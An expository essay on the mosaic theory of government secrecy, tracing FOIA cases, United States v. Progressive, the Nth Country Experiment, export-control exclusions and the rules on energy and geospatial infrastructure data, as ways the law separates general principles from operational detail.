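In *Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976), a court ordered the department to release a list of report titles, the kind of list that Quist thought it should never have classified. A reader learns the same thing from the title of a report on, say, corrosion in aluminium fittings whether it appears in a list or on the report's cover.

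In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), Morton Halperin, a former council official, sought the titles of the council's memoranda. The court let the council withhold both the titles and the dates of the memoranda. A date can make an otherwise uninformative title revealing. For example, the title of a memorandum on who might succeed an ally's ruler, dated a month before a coup, would suggest that the US government had expected the coup.

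*Taylor v. Army* (1982) concerned ratings of how ready individual Army units were for combat. An enemy could learn about a single battalion from its rating, and could find where the whole Army was weakest by comparing the ratings of all units. The D.C. Circuit reversed a trial judge's order to release the ratings. The court applied President Carter's classification order, which lacked the words about context that President Reagan's order later added.

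The last case was again about report titles. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker peace organisation, asked for the Defense Department's indexes of research reports. In 1987 a federal appeals court accepted that a compilation could be secret even if its items were not, but sent the case back so the trial judge could examine how much of the information was already public.

The dates and the ratings allowed comparisons that no single item allowed. Plain titles were much weaker evidence of a secret, and the length of the list did not decide any of these cases. But *Florence* and the Quakers' case concerned similar lists and had different outcomes, so the period probably explains part of the difference. In the eleven years between them, the courts decided *Halkin* and *Sims*, and judges became more willing to accept mosaic arguments.

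### What counts as already public

A requester may reply that the pieces, or even the conclusion, are already public. Courts accept this only if the government has officially released the same information. According to the Department of Justice's guide, a newspaper article, a congressional report or a clerical mistake by the agency is not enough. In 2017 a judge even let the Justice Department withhold printouts from Westlaw, a commercial database of legal materials, because they could reveal something that was not evident from each document alone. The sensitive information was presumably which pages someone had chosen to print.

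Official confirmation can remove doubt about a published report. The Soviet Union could not be sure that the *Wall Street Journal* was right about lithium in January 1954, and a government record would have settled the question. But this point is hard to reconcile with the mosaic argument, in which the reader is a skilled analyst who builds conclusions from scraps. Such an analyst also reads newspapers, so the disputed record adds less when more is already unofficially known.

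Requesters have occasionally used mosaic reasoning themselves. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for records about drone strikes, the CIA gave a *Glomar response*, refusing to confirm or deny that it had any. The President, his counterterrorism adviser and the CIA's director had all discussed drone strikes in public. None had explicitly confirmed that the CIA had an interest in the strikes, but in 2013 the D.C. Circuit considered their statements together and held that the CIA could no longer plausibly deny that interest.

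The same court rejected a similar argument in 2021. President Trump had tweeted about ending payments to Syrian rebels, and a journalist argued that the CIA must therefore have records of the payments. The court found several plausible readings of the tweet and required certainty before a record could be released, although a plausible inference is enough to withhold one.

### The FBI's payments to Twitter

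On 4 February 2026 a court applied these ideas to payment records. Companies can charge the government for the cost of finding and handing over users' data. In December 2022 a journalist published an internal email about such payments from Twitter, now called X. According to Judicial Watch, a conservative group that campaigns for open government, the email put the amount Twitter had collected since October 2019 at $3,415,323. The email was dated 10 February 2021, so the average was roughly $640,000 a quarter.

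Judicial Watch asked the FBI for its records of payments to Twitter. The FBI first gave a Glomar response, and Judicial Watch sued. The dispute narrowed to the total the FBI paid each quarter from 2016 to 2023. *Court opinions issued Feb. 4, 2026* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that the court let the FBI black out those totals under Exemption 7(E), which protects law enforcement techniques. The FBI therefore did not have to show that the amounts were classified.

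The court feared that readers could infer from the payments how often the FBI uses such requests and which platforms it prioritises. If a request cost $200 on average, payments of $640,000 in one quarter would imply 3,200 requests. If payments halved in the next quarter, a criminal might conclude that the FBI had turned its attention elsewhere.

Twitter has published totals of the requests it receives from governments, so the public already knows that the requests exist. The court acknowledged this but said the payment amounts would show how heavily the FBI relies on such requests. The distinction is fair because Twitter's totals combine requests from many agencies, while the payments come only from the FBI.

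But the inference is weaker than it looks. Some requests take far more work than others, so one expensive case could double a quarter's bill. A criminal choosing between platforms would also need to know how much the FBI paid Twitter's competitors. The FBI could reply that someone would request those figures next. Still, it is hard to see how a total from early 2016 would help anyone hide from the FBI ten years later, and the court could have considered the older quarters separately.

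Judicial Watch conceded that harm from disclosure was foreseeable, which may be one reason the court did not press the FBI harder. Since 2016, FOIA has generally required an agency to show such harm as well as an exemption that covers the record, so the court had to decide only whether the exemption applied.

The same day, another judge in the same court ruled on a woman's request for records about her mother's work at the CIA. According to Mulvey, the judge accepted a plausible explanation of why two records more than 50 years old were still too sensitive to release, and declined to read them. But the judge did not accept the CIA's claim that it was protecting the privacy of people outside the agency, because the CIA had made no real effort to find out whether they were still alive. Courts could ask equally simple factual questions about mosaics.

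### Pozen's criticism

David Pozen, then a Yale law student, made the best-known case against this deference in a 2005 article. In the abstract, reprinted in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he calls the theory "essentially valid" but argues that agencies apply it far too broadly and in ways that nobody can disprove.

The claim that harmless pieces add up to a secret can be impossible to disprove. Suppose the reporter shows that the laundry bills reveal nothing alone. The base agrees, since the mosaic argument already assumes that each piece is harmless by itself. The reporter then shows that the bills reveal nothing in combination with any public document. The base replies that an adversary may hold some other piece that neither of them knows about, and no evidence could count against this. If the base has to name the other piece and the conclusion, the reporter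 can test the claim by checking the contract and doing the arithmetic.

The same vagueness makes the argument overbroad. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen pointed out that almost any fact could become dangerous in some context, so the argument has no natural limit, and that agencies may turn to it when their other reasons are weak. The worst example he gave was *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft* (2002). After the September 2001 attacks, the government closed every deportation hearing in a category it called "special interest", instead of arguing for secrecy case by case. One federal appeals court accepted this policy, but another rejected it that year in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, partly because it saw no limit to the government's reasoning.

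In the New Jersey case, the government replied that judges cannot see the rest of the mosaic, so a judge who finds a detail harmless may not know what a terrorist group already knows. This is a serious argument, since Alchian's colleagues at RAND would have seen more in a lithium producer's share price than a judge would. Pozen still found it odd, and asked why a court should be less able than anyone else to see what the hearings might reveal. Intelligence officers do have an advantage, but they can share it by describing the other pieces in a private affidavit, and if they cannot describe any, they cannot see the mosaic either.

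Pozen accepted that courts should defer to reasonable arguments, but he objected to giving the word "mosaic" special weight, because people combine pieces of information whenever they learn anything, so every secrecy case is a mosaic case. He also admitted that the government's winning record proves little about the theory, because it wins most national security cases anyway.

By his count, only one mosaic claim had failed under FOIA by 2005. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter wanted summary statistics on how often the FBI used warrants that let it search property without immediately telling the owner. The government argued that criminals could adapt if they knew the pattern. The court examined that argument for itself, found it too weak and ordered the release. The FBI won with much the same argument about its quarterly payments to Twitter, though payments to a single company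 do reveal more than summary statistics about a type of warrant.

### Operation Mosaic

Pozen's complaint would matter less if someone had measured how often people assemble secrets from released records, which the FBI apparently tried to do. In 1982 its director, William Webster, published an article describing a test called Operation Mosaic. *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, a 2019 D.C. Circuit ruling reproduced on FindLaw, recounts the article's argument that requesters could expose informants and investigations by combining innocuous FBI records with records released at other times or with their own knowledge.

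The part about the requester's own knowledge is the most convincing. Suppose a gang leader obtains his FBI file. The FBI has blacked out an informant's name but left in the date of a meeting that the informant described. Most readers learn nothing from the date, but the gang leader remembers that only two other people were there. Webster thought the problem was perhaps greatest in organised crime and foreign counterintelligence, where requesters may already know a lot.

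Ryan Shapiro, a researcher who studies government secrecy, used FOIA to request the FBI's records of Operation Mosaic, a test of the mosaic theory. The Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018), a summary of the trial judge's ruling, describes the operation as a "research and public relations effort" of the mid-to-late 1970s. The judge found the FBI's searches adequate. He also let the FBI withhold some file numbers, partly on the mosaic argument that readers could cross-reference them with other information to learn about its staff and investigations.

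The main issue on appeal was a working spreadsheet of 28 files that the FBI had first marked as relevant or possibly relevant. The FBI gave it to Shapiro after he also asked for records about how it had handled his requests. It later told him that no records matched because the files were either irrelevant or destroyed, without saying which applied to some of them. The D.C. Circuit noted that the FBI might not have had to release the spreadsheet at all, but held that once Shapiro had it, the FBI needed to explain why it had changed its mind and how it knew that files had been destroyed.

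A separate search for "Operation Mosaic" found five files. Two concerned human trafficking and mentioned a business with "Mosaic" in its name. The FBI said only that the other three contained counterintelligence and organised crime information. Webster had singled out those two subjects, so the court sent the case back for a better explanation.

The appeals court's opinion does not describe how the FBI ran the test or how often anyone completed a mosaic. Webster's article therefore supports the claim that such combinations are possible, but does not show how common they are. To estimate that, the FBI could have given analysts a set of released records, asked them to name the informants, and compared their answers with its own files, counting the wrong answers as well as the right ones. If analysts named 20 people and only two were informants, the records would be poor evidence of who the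 informants were, but a violent gang might still act on such guesses and harm 18 people who had told the FBI nothing.

### Questions for a reviewer

Judges, and the agency staff who review requests before anyone sues, can test a mosaic claim without knowing everything an intelligence service knows. They can put these questions to whoever wants to withhold the record, who can answer in a private affidavit if necessary.

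1. What would the reader conclude? "How many people live on the base, and when a unit leaves" is an answer. "Something about our operations" is not.
2. Which other pieces would the reader need, and who has them? The laundry contract is public, so the danger is real. If the price were secret and well protected, the bills would reveal much less.
3. What does this record add to what people can already find out, officially or not? If residents can count the buses leaving the base, the bills may add very little.
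4. How reliable is the inference? A bill may also fall because of a holiday or a broken washing machine. The agency could compare old bills with its own records of how many people were there.
5. What harm would follow, and would it still follow today? A deployment that ended five years ago needs less protection than next month's, unless the old bills reveal a pattern that the base still follows.
6. Which parts could the agency release safely? If only the monthly amounts reveal movements, it has no reason to withhold the rest of the bill.
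7. What would the same argument not cover? The base also buys food, electricity and bus tickets, and all of them vary with the number of people. An agency that would withhold all of these records should say so, and one that would release some of them should explain why laundry is different.

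## Where the law divides general principles from operational detail

Nobody can review every physics lecture, engineering drawing and map individually, so legislators and regulators have tried to write rules in advance that leave general principles unrestricted and control operational detail. *General principles* are theory and method that apply to many cases, such as the physics taught in universities. *Operational detail* consists of specific facts about a particular design, facility, organisation or transaction that help someone act on it, such as the shape of the key to a building's front door.

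### What the Smyth Report could reveal

The US Army needed such a rule in the summer of 1945, because it had built the atomic bomb in secret and would have to tell the public something once it had used it. On 12 August, six days after Hiroshima, the War Department released a book-length account by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, now known as the Smyth Report.

Reviewers checked Smyth's text against written criteria. Each piece of information had to help readers understand the project or be of real scientific interest. It also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

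- Competent scientists generally knew it already.
- They could deduce it from what they knew, together with the fact that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs.
- A group of 15 scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

Smyth could therefore explain fission and chain reactions, which physicists had discussed in print before the war, but not how the parts of the bombs worked. Quist's guideline of 15 person-years probably came from the last condition.

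Under all of these conditions, the deciding factor is how much work publication would save a rival, not whether a fact is general or specific. A very general fact can save a lot of work. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the early controls, gives an example from 1940, when physicists in the United States were voluntarily holding back papers on fission. One withheld paper reported how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, a basic property of the element, and the result showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity.

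The physicists did not always agree on what to hold back. In the same year, a team at Berkeley published its discovery of the element neptunium. The paper contained a clue to a second route to a bomb, and some British scientists were so annoyed that their embassy officially protested.

### Restricted Data starts out secret

Congress first tried to divide atomic energy information by type. Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945 would have restricted "related technical information" but left "basic scientific information" free. The draft counted theory and achievable results as basic, but not the processes for achieving them.

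The carbon measurement suggests why legislators found this line hard to draw. Because it is a result rather than a process, the bill would apparently have left it unrestricted, even though a reactor builder could use it to decide which material to order. Early in 1946 the public also learned that Soviet spies had been collecting atomic information in the United States and Canada. The Atomic Energy Act that Congress passed that summer dropped the distinction and controlled nearly all atomic information.

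The present Act, from 1954, does much the same. It defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

The definition sets no minimum level of detail or potential damage. Read literally, it covers a first-year lecture on how a reactor works. The lecture is allowed because the government has since declassified most of the underlying science, while the design of a particular warhead remains secret. The line between principles and detail therefore comes from decades of declassification decisions rather than from the statute. Other national security information follows the reverse procedure and is unclassified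 until an official classifies it.

Lawyers call such information "born secret", even if someone derives it without classified sources. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information in 1976. The government classified his work.

It has also classified inventions by private companies. Secrecy News, a publication of the Federation of American Scientists, first described SILEX, a privately developed process for enriching uranium, as the only such case. It published a correction because two current and former heads of the Energy Department's classification office remembered others, including some laser fusion technology from the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice instructing "any person" working on isotope separation to report to the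 commission once a process had worked, so that it could tell them what was classified.

The Act punishes people for communicating Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that somebody will use the data to injure it or to give a foreign nation an advantage. Having an idea is not itself an offense under the Act. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance, as it did in 1979.

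### *United States v. Progressive*

Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot, believed that official secrecy about the hydrogen bomb prevented public debate without keeping the bomb from anyone. He read published articles and encyclopedias and interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. In February 1979 he finished an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin.

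The managing editor sent the department a copy to check for technical accuracy. The department could not object to a passage without confirming to Morland that he had got it right. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data at the Secret level, and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

#### The argument about combinations

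The magazine argued that a diligent person could find all the article's information independently. The government conceded that some of it was public. But according to the judge's summary, the government claimed the power to classify public information that became dangerous when drawn together, "synthesized and collated". It argued that the danger lay in the article's explanation of "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

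This took the mosaic argument further than the FOIA cases or Marchetti's case had. Morland had never promised secrecy, and the government wanted to control a combination of information that he had put together himself.

Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction on 26 March. His opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), shows his unease. He believed it was the first such order against a publication in American history. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches. He recalled that French physicists in the 1930s had overlooked an elementary point about chain reactions, and that nobody noticed for about a year.

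Warren also gave weight to the skill Morland needed to recognise which public facts mattered, ask the right questions and make the right guesses. So Morland's ability to write the article did not prove that its contents were available to everyone.

Warren based his decision on the difference between the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage freedom of the press, but a later court could correct him, whereas wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war. He also saw no plausible reason why readers needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. This reasoning is hard to resist when the possible harm is so large, but it depends little on how likely the harm is, so a judge could use it to stop almost any article about a sufficiently terrible weapon.

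Warren had offered both sides mediation, as the Federation of American Scientists had suggested, but they did not reach an agreement. The federation had warned that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA (the technique of joining genetic material from different sources), might one day raise the same problem.

#### The library shelf

The lawsuit made more people curious. In a radio talk recorded by MPR (1979), the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said that the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter, Joe Manning, to public libraries to see what he could find. The magazine's lawyers took Manning's articles back to court. They had also learned that two government reports on the subject had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years, after officials declassified them by mistake. The two sides agreed that one of these reports contained all three concepts that the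 government called the essential secret.

In June Warren refused to lift the injunction. In his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), he dismissed the newspaper and magazine articles as too speculative. He also held that the library reports had not entered the public domain, because the government had released them by mistake and removed them once it noticed. He could not tell whether a foreign scientist had read them before then.

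For this he relied on the official-disclosure rule from *Knopf v. Colby*, the case about Marchetti's book. That rule makes sense for a former CIA officer like Marchetti, whose word carries authority, but it fits poorly for a freelance writer like Morland, who could not officially confirm anything.

The second opinion also shows that the case was a weaker test of the mosaic argument than it had seemed. Warren explained that in March he had found possibly two of the three concepts in public sources, but not the third. He had therefore stopped publication of something he believed was still secret by itself, and did not have to decide whether facts that are all public can become secret when combined.

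#### How the case ended

On 16 September 1979 another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter to a senator in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in the case, set out much the same ideas as Morland's article. The government dropped its suit the next day, and *The Progressive* printed the article in its November issue.

Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* describes the case as one of the few in which an American court has blocked publication of a story. The appeals court never ruled on the injunction, so the theory that the government may classify a combination of public facts rests on one trial judge's preliminary order. The order delayed the article by about six months but could not bind Hansen or anyone else working on the same problem.

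### The Nth Country Experiment

Warren had to guess how much an outsider could work out from public sources. A government laboratory had already tested this for the simpler atomic bomb. In the early 1960s, American officials worried about which country would acquire nuclear weapons next, and called it the "Nth country". According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, wanted to know what "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could achieve with unclassified information.

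The most detailed account comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents. In spring 1964 the laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had both recently earned physics doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their task was to produce a credible design for a weapon that would give a small country "a significant effect on their foreign relations".

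The physicists could use published literature, unclassified technical help and the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified information. The organisers also worried about accidental hints, such as a specialist raising an eyebrow at a wrong idea, so the physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It took almost three, although the physicists worked only part-time and spent about three person-years on it. They could have finished sooner, but chose the harder of two approaches partly because it was more interesting. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care less about interesting problems and more about quick results.

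In 1967 the physicists submitted their design for a hypothetical test, then toured government agencies to brief officials. They learned that the design would probably have worked only after their last briefing at Livermore. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

The secret therefore gave much less protection than people had assumed, at least against physicists of this quality. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of American doctorates in their field. Unlike the wartime scientists, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible. The conditions were not perfectly controlled either, because their report included a section on possible security leaks they had noticed at the laboratory and in the open literature.

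A country with a bomb design would also need nuclear material, and control of that material remained the main obstacle for a new nuclear power. The report estimated that a plant to make it would cost about $60 million, plus some $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred workers. The physicists also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing one, which gives some support to Warren's view that hints about hydrogen bombs were worth protecting.

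Three person-years is one fifth of the 15 that the Smyth Report's criteria allowed. Applied literally in 1967, those criteria might have let the government publish the design, because a small group could discover it anyway. Instead, the government kept it secret. The physicists held clearances for nuclear secrets from the beginning, because whatever they produced would immediately be Restricted Data. Officials could disclose little more than that the team had succeeded using only unclassified sources.

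The Energy Department still withholds the list of publications that the team consulted. Every item on the list was public, but the selection is revealing, as it was with the nine papers that Quist's metallurgist marked.

### What export controls leave free

US export controls cover information as well as goods. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign student in a Boston laboratory can count as an export and require a licence. Without exceptions, the rules would make engineering difficult to teach.

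The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military items. Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* quotes the regulations' exclusion of "general scientific, mathematical, or engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities". The regulations also exclude information in the public domain. A lecturer may therefore explain to a class of foreign students why fins keep a rocket stable, but would need permission to show them the drawings for a particular missile's fins.

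The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department administers, cover mostly civilian items that also have military uses. They protect teaching differently, by excluding information that an instructor releases in a catalogue course or its teaching laboratory, according to UMBC's *Export Control Definitions and Commonly Used Phrases*. UTC's *Export Exclusions* adds that this exclusion applies even if the teaching concerns controlled items.

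Suppose a professor knows an unusual way to coat turbine blades that the Commerce Department's rules control. The professor may teach it in a course listed in the university's catalogue, but might need a licence to email the course slides to an engineer abroad. If the coating came under the arms regulations instead, the professor would have to consider whether other universities commonly teach it. The Commerce rule is easier to follow because it depends on the setting, but it leaves some quite specific information uncontrolled. Exempting only general principles fits the danger more closely, although a lecturer at the edge of a field may not know what is commonly taught elsewhere.

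Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023), the Commerce Department's rules exclude research results if the research is fundamental and the work is "intended to be published". For example, a laboratory may discuss its findings about a new alloy with foreign colleagues if it is free to publish them. If the sponsor can forbid publication, the same findings lose the exclusion and may need a licence. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so if a manufacturer lends the laboratory controlled drawings for the project, the drawings stay controlled.

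Published information is normally exempt from these rules too, but a computer file posted online remains controlled if a 3D printer or milling machine can use it directly to make a firearm or its frame, even though anyone can download it. A printed article explaining how the same gun works is not controlled, so the rule separates principles from detail by how much work the reader would still have to do to make the gun.

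### Pipelines, dams and their valves

The law draws this line most explicitly to protect energy infrastructure. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydroelectric dams and approves interstate gas pipelines, used to make most of its files public. After the attacks of September 2001, it withdrew tens of thousands of documents, then spent more than a year deciding which to restore.

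The current definition is in section 388.113 of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's regulations, *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020). It covers "specific engineering, vulnerability, or detailed design information" about existing or proposed infrastructure, but only if the information relates details about producing, moving or distributing energy, could be useful to someone planning an attack, is exempt from disclosure under FOIA, and "does not simply give the general location" of the infrastructure.

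The order that created the system, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* (2003), leaves government maps of pipeline routes public but restricts diagrams of the valves and pipes at a compressor station. It also leaves public a drawing of where the buildings stand at a gas site, unless the drawing labels one of them as the control centre.

Most commenters on the proposal wanted the Commission to protect locations as well. Some argued that if it acted first, others would follow and the maps in circulation would gradually go out of date. The Commission checked the internet, found that some maps withdrawn after the attacks were already back, and concluded that a terrorist could locate most energy infrastructure anyway. People who live near a proposed pipeline also need to know its route to object. As a compromise, the Commission told companies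 to put the unprotected location maps in a separate volume, which the public could read in its reference room but not online.

Even this clear distinction is awkward to apply in detail. The 2003 order protects the coordinates of equipment at dams if they are accurate to "two decimal points" or better, but it doesn't give the unit. A hundredth of a degree of latitude is about 1.1 kilometres, while a hundredth of a second is about 30 centimetres. If the Commission meant degrees, it was protecting coordinates much less precise than the maps it released.

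### What the rules have in common

These rules depend on some combination of how specific the information is, how much it would help an adversary, and whether it is already public.

| Rule | Must the information be specific? | Must it help an adversary? | Does earlier publication free it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth Report criteria | No | Yes, by saving work on a bomb | Yes, if competent scientists generally knew it |
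| Restricted Data | No | Not for it to be secret, but usually for a prosecution | Only if the government declassified it |
| Arms export rules | Yes, since common principles are free | No, because a list of military items already decides that | Generally |
| Commerce Department export rules | Not always, since the setting can matter more | No, because a list decides that too | Generally, except for some gun files |
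| Energy infrastructure rule | Yes | Yes | Not automatically, but the Commission has been reluctant to withhold locations available elsewhere |

The export and infrastructure rules rely mainly on specificity because people can judge it by looking at the document. A clerk can tell a valve diagram from a route map without knowing what terrorists are planning. Usefulness to an adversary is closer to what the rules are meant to prevent, but judging it requires a forecast, and "could be useful" excludes very little. A route map is useful to an attacker too, so the Commission needed a separate exception for location.

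Considering whether information has already been published mainly helps prevent pointless secrecy. The rules differ most on how much earlier publication matters when the stakes are highest. The export rules allow an engineer to rely on a published article, but Morland could not rely on a report from a public library shelf.

### When a reader can derive the detail

All these rules separate principles from details, although a skilled reader can often infer one from the other. The Commission's lists, for example, leave topographic maps and drawings of a reservoir's extent unprotected, but protect information about which areas would flood if the dam failed. A civil engineering student could use the unprotected maps to make a rough estimate of the flooded area. The protected information is more accurate, so the rule still withholds something from the student, though less than it withholds from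 most people.

Warren knew of a more famous case, in which the British physicist G. I. Taylor calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from photographs in *Life* magazine. Taylor used public photographs and general physics, but the answer was an official secret. Warren took this as evidence that a rare person can discover what remains hidden from everyone else. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that such people are less rare than he thought, if they have enough time.

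The rules treat derived information differently. The infrastructure rule applies only to information that a federal agency has received or produced, so it does not cover the student's estimate until somebody submits it to an agency. Under the export rules, a researcher who derives a result in fundamental research may publish it. Only the Atomic Energy Act treats a derived answer as secret no matter who derives it. Even then, the government can act only if it finds out about the answer. It found out about Morland's article because his editor had mailed it a copy.

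Like classifying a compilation, controlling the detail therefore delays an adversary by roughly the time needed to rebuild it. Even if the delay is short, the control may be worthwhile when the adversary's mistakes are likely and serious, because the adversary has to test a derived detail before trusting it as much as a stolen official version.

Quist's classifiers were supposed to allow for this by assuming an expert reader, but the infrastructure rule doesn't call for that assumption. In June 2026 a group of grid operators and utilities asked the Commission to strengthen the rule. Their *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026) warns that disclosures that look low-risk individually "may compound" when somebody applies advanced analysis to enough of them. It also mentions a 2020 complaint that transmission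 network data that once gave attackers little help had become more useful as technology improved.

The petitioners nevertheless saw no need to change the definition. They asked mainly for stricter confidentiality agreements and common rules for data exchange between companies, partly because someone whom one operator refuses may get the same network data from a less careful neighbour. Those measures would make the controlled details harder to steal but would not affect a reader who works from the free maps.

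Zhang and Henderson draw a more radical conclusion from Morland and Phillips. They suggest that if ordinary people can reconstruct nuclear secrets with the help of AI, governments should perhaps rely less on restricting information and more on controlling the later steps in building a weapon. Governments can already do this for nuclear weapons, because they can guard plutonium even after a design becomes public. A gas company has no equivalent for its compressor stations, apart from fences, guards and spare parts.

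## How to release single records while limiting the whole collection

Rules that sort documents by type, like those on pipelines and dams, don't help much when all the records are of one type. If a builder asks a county water department where the valve on one street is, the department should answer. A request for the positions of all 9,000 valves and what each one supplies is more worrying, even though the file contains only 9,000 answers of the same kind.

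### The three questions of 2005

After the September 2001 attacks, some American offices withdrew maps and data without asking how much an attacker would gain from them or who else needed them. One office could withhold a map that another still published. The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) set out a common procedure for data that describe where things are and what they are like. The procedure has 14 steps, but the decision depends mainly on three questions, and an office may restrict its data only if the answer to all three is yes.

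1. *Is the information useful to an attacker?* It might reveal a choke point, for example, or the hours when guards change shift. The existence of a facility and its general layout do not count, much as in the energy regulator's definition of critical infrastructure information.
2. *Is it unavailable elsewhere?* The office should check other maps, telephone directories, libraries and technical publications, including old ones, and consider what a passer-by can see.
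3. *Does the security risk outweigh the benefit of publishing?* People outside the office may benefit more than anyone inside it, so the office should ask them.

The third question can be hard even when the facts are clear. If one site stores 50,000 pounds of a dangerous chemical and another stores 20, an attacker would prefer the first, but the neighbours also want to know which one they live beside. The committee asks whether it would be enough to disclose the chemical's presence but not the quantity, and leaves the answer to the office.

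Suppose the water department's file has a column naming the hospital or factory that each valve supplies. The column would help an attacker, because anybody can see the valve covers in the street but not which of them supplies the hospital. Builders need the valves' positions but hardly ever need the column, so the risk of releasing it outweighs the benefit.

The department should first try changing the data. It deletes the column and asks the same questions about the shortened file. The answer to the second question is now no, because the covers are visible, so the department can publish. If no change had helped, the department could have restricted the file, for instance to the fire service, but only with legal authority. The guidelines don't grant that authority, and a public records law may require the department to release the file anyway.

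The committee also warns offices that the police and security staff who advise them know about attacks but tend to overestimate the risk from maps, and may not know how much is already public.

The procedure is weakest for combined data. The committee says such data present "special challenges" and may or may not be sensitive. It says whoever combines data should apply the three questions to the result and consult the owners of any sensitive sources. That does not help the water department if its file is harmless alone and becomes dangerous only when someone combines it with a harmless file from the electricity company.

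### What RAND found in 629 datasets

The three questions closely follow RAND's *Mapping the Risks* (2004), a study for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps for the US military and intelligence services. The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes and offices that published geospatial information. From these they picked 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain something sensitive, so the sample should overstate the danger in federal data as a whole.

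Targeting specialists then graded how useful each dataset would be to an attacker. The top grade meant the attacker could not carry out the attack without it, and the next grade meant it might be useful but was not necessary. The team also looked for the same information elsewhere, partly by searching more than 2,000 non-federal websites.

| Finding | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
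| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to replace | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attacker | 0 | 0% |

The targeting specialists ruled out most of the apparent danger after examining the data, and the team ruled out most of the rest after finding the same information in other sources. For example, a federal website showed a picture of the Houchin oil platform off California, but so did the websites of the county and a scuba-diving magazine.

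By then, agencies had withdrawn or password-protected all four datasets in the third row. They had also withdrawn 35 others, none of which RAND considered significant enough to need a closer look on security grounds. RAND's grades were rough judgements, though, and its researchers could not examine two of the four because they were behind passwords.

RAND also tested making coordinates less precise, a remedy the guidelines later suggested. For a representative large facility, errors typical of medium-resolution images hardly reduced an attacker's chance of success. An attacker can also visit the site or choose a better-known target. Deleting the hospital column from the valve file protects more than moving every valve 20 metres on the map, because a visitor could find a valve's true position but couldn't recover the deleted column.

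The study did not cover new information that someone might create by combining sources. Its findings were generally reassuring, except about data that reveal a little-known weakness, such as a choke point in a power grid or telecommunications network.

### Sean Gorman's dissertation

Sean Gorman, a graduate student at George Mason University in Virginia, had already found such choke points. He had set out to map the physical infrastructure of the internet and measure its economic effects. Blumenfeld (2003) described the result in the *Washington Post* as a map of American business and industry and the fibre-optic network that connects them. Gorman could click on a bank in Manhattan and see which communication lines ran into it, and he used mathematical formulas to look for the most critical links. All his material was public and came from the internet.

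One of Gorman's professors had called the work "tedious and unimportant". Richard Clarke, until recently the White House's head of cyberterrorism, thought Gorman should hand it in and get his grade, and that he and his professor should then burn it. Gorman and his research partner, Laurie Schintler, showed the map to technology chiefs from large financial firms, clicked on a single cable into a Manhattan office, and brought up the names of 25 telecommunications providers. The executives suggested not letting the pair leave with the laptop.

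Government officials discussed classifying the work, but the classification rules did not cover Gorman, a student who had used public sources. Kathleen Sullivan, the dean of Stanford Law School, said that an order not to publish would be unconstitutional, but that the government could use research money to encourage silence. An official at the Department of Homeland Security was helping Gorman's research centre seek federal funding while recommending that it not distribute the details. The university decided that Gorman would publish only the most general parts, and it made the researchers work in a locked room and take out their own rubbish.

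The second of the three questions is ambiguous because an office can ask it about the individual pieces of information or about the conclusion they support. Every piece of Gorman's map was available elsewhere, so an office that asked about the pieces would publish the map. But the choke points were presumably not marked in any of the sources, so an office that asked about the conclusion would go on to weigh risk against benefit. RAND had asked about the pieces, so its findings are compatible with the officials' alarm.

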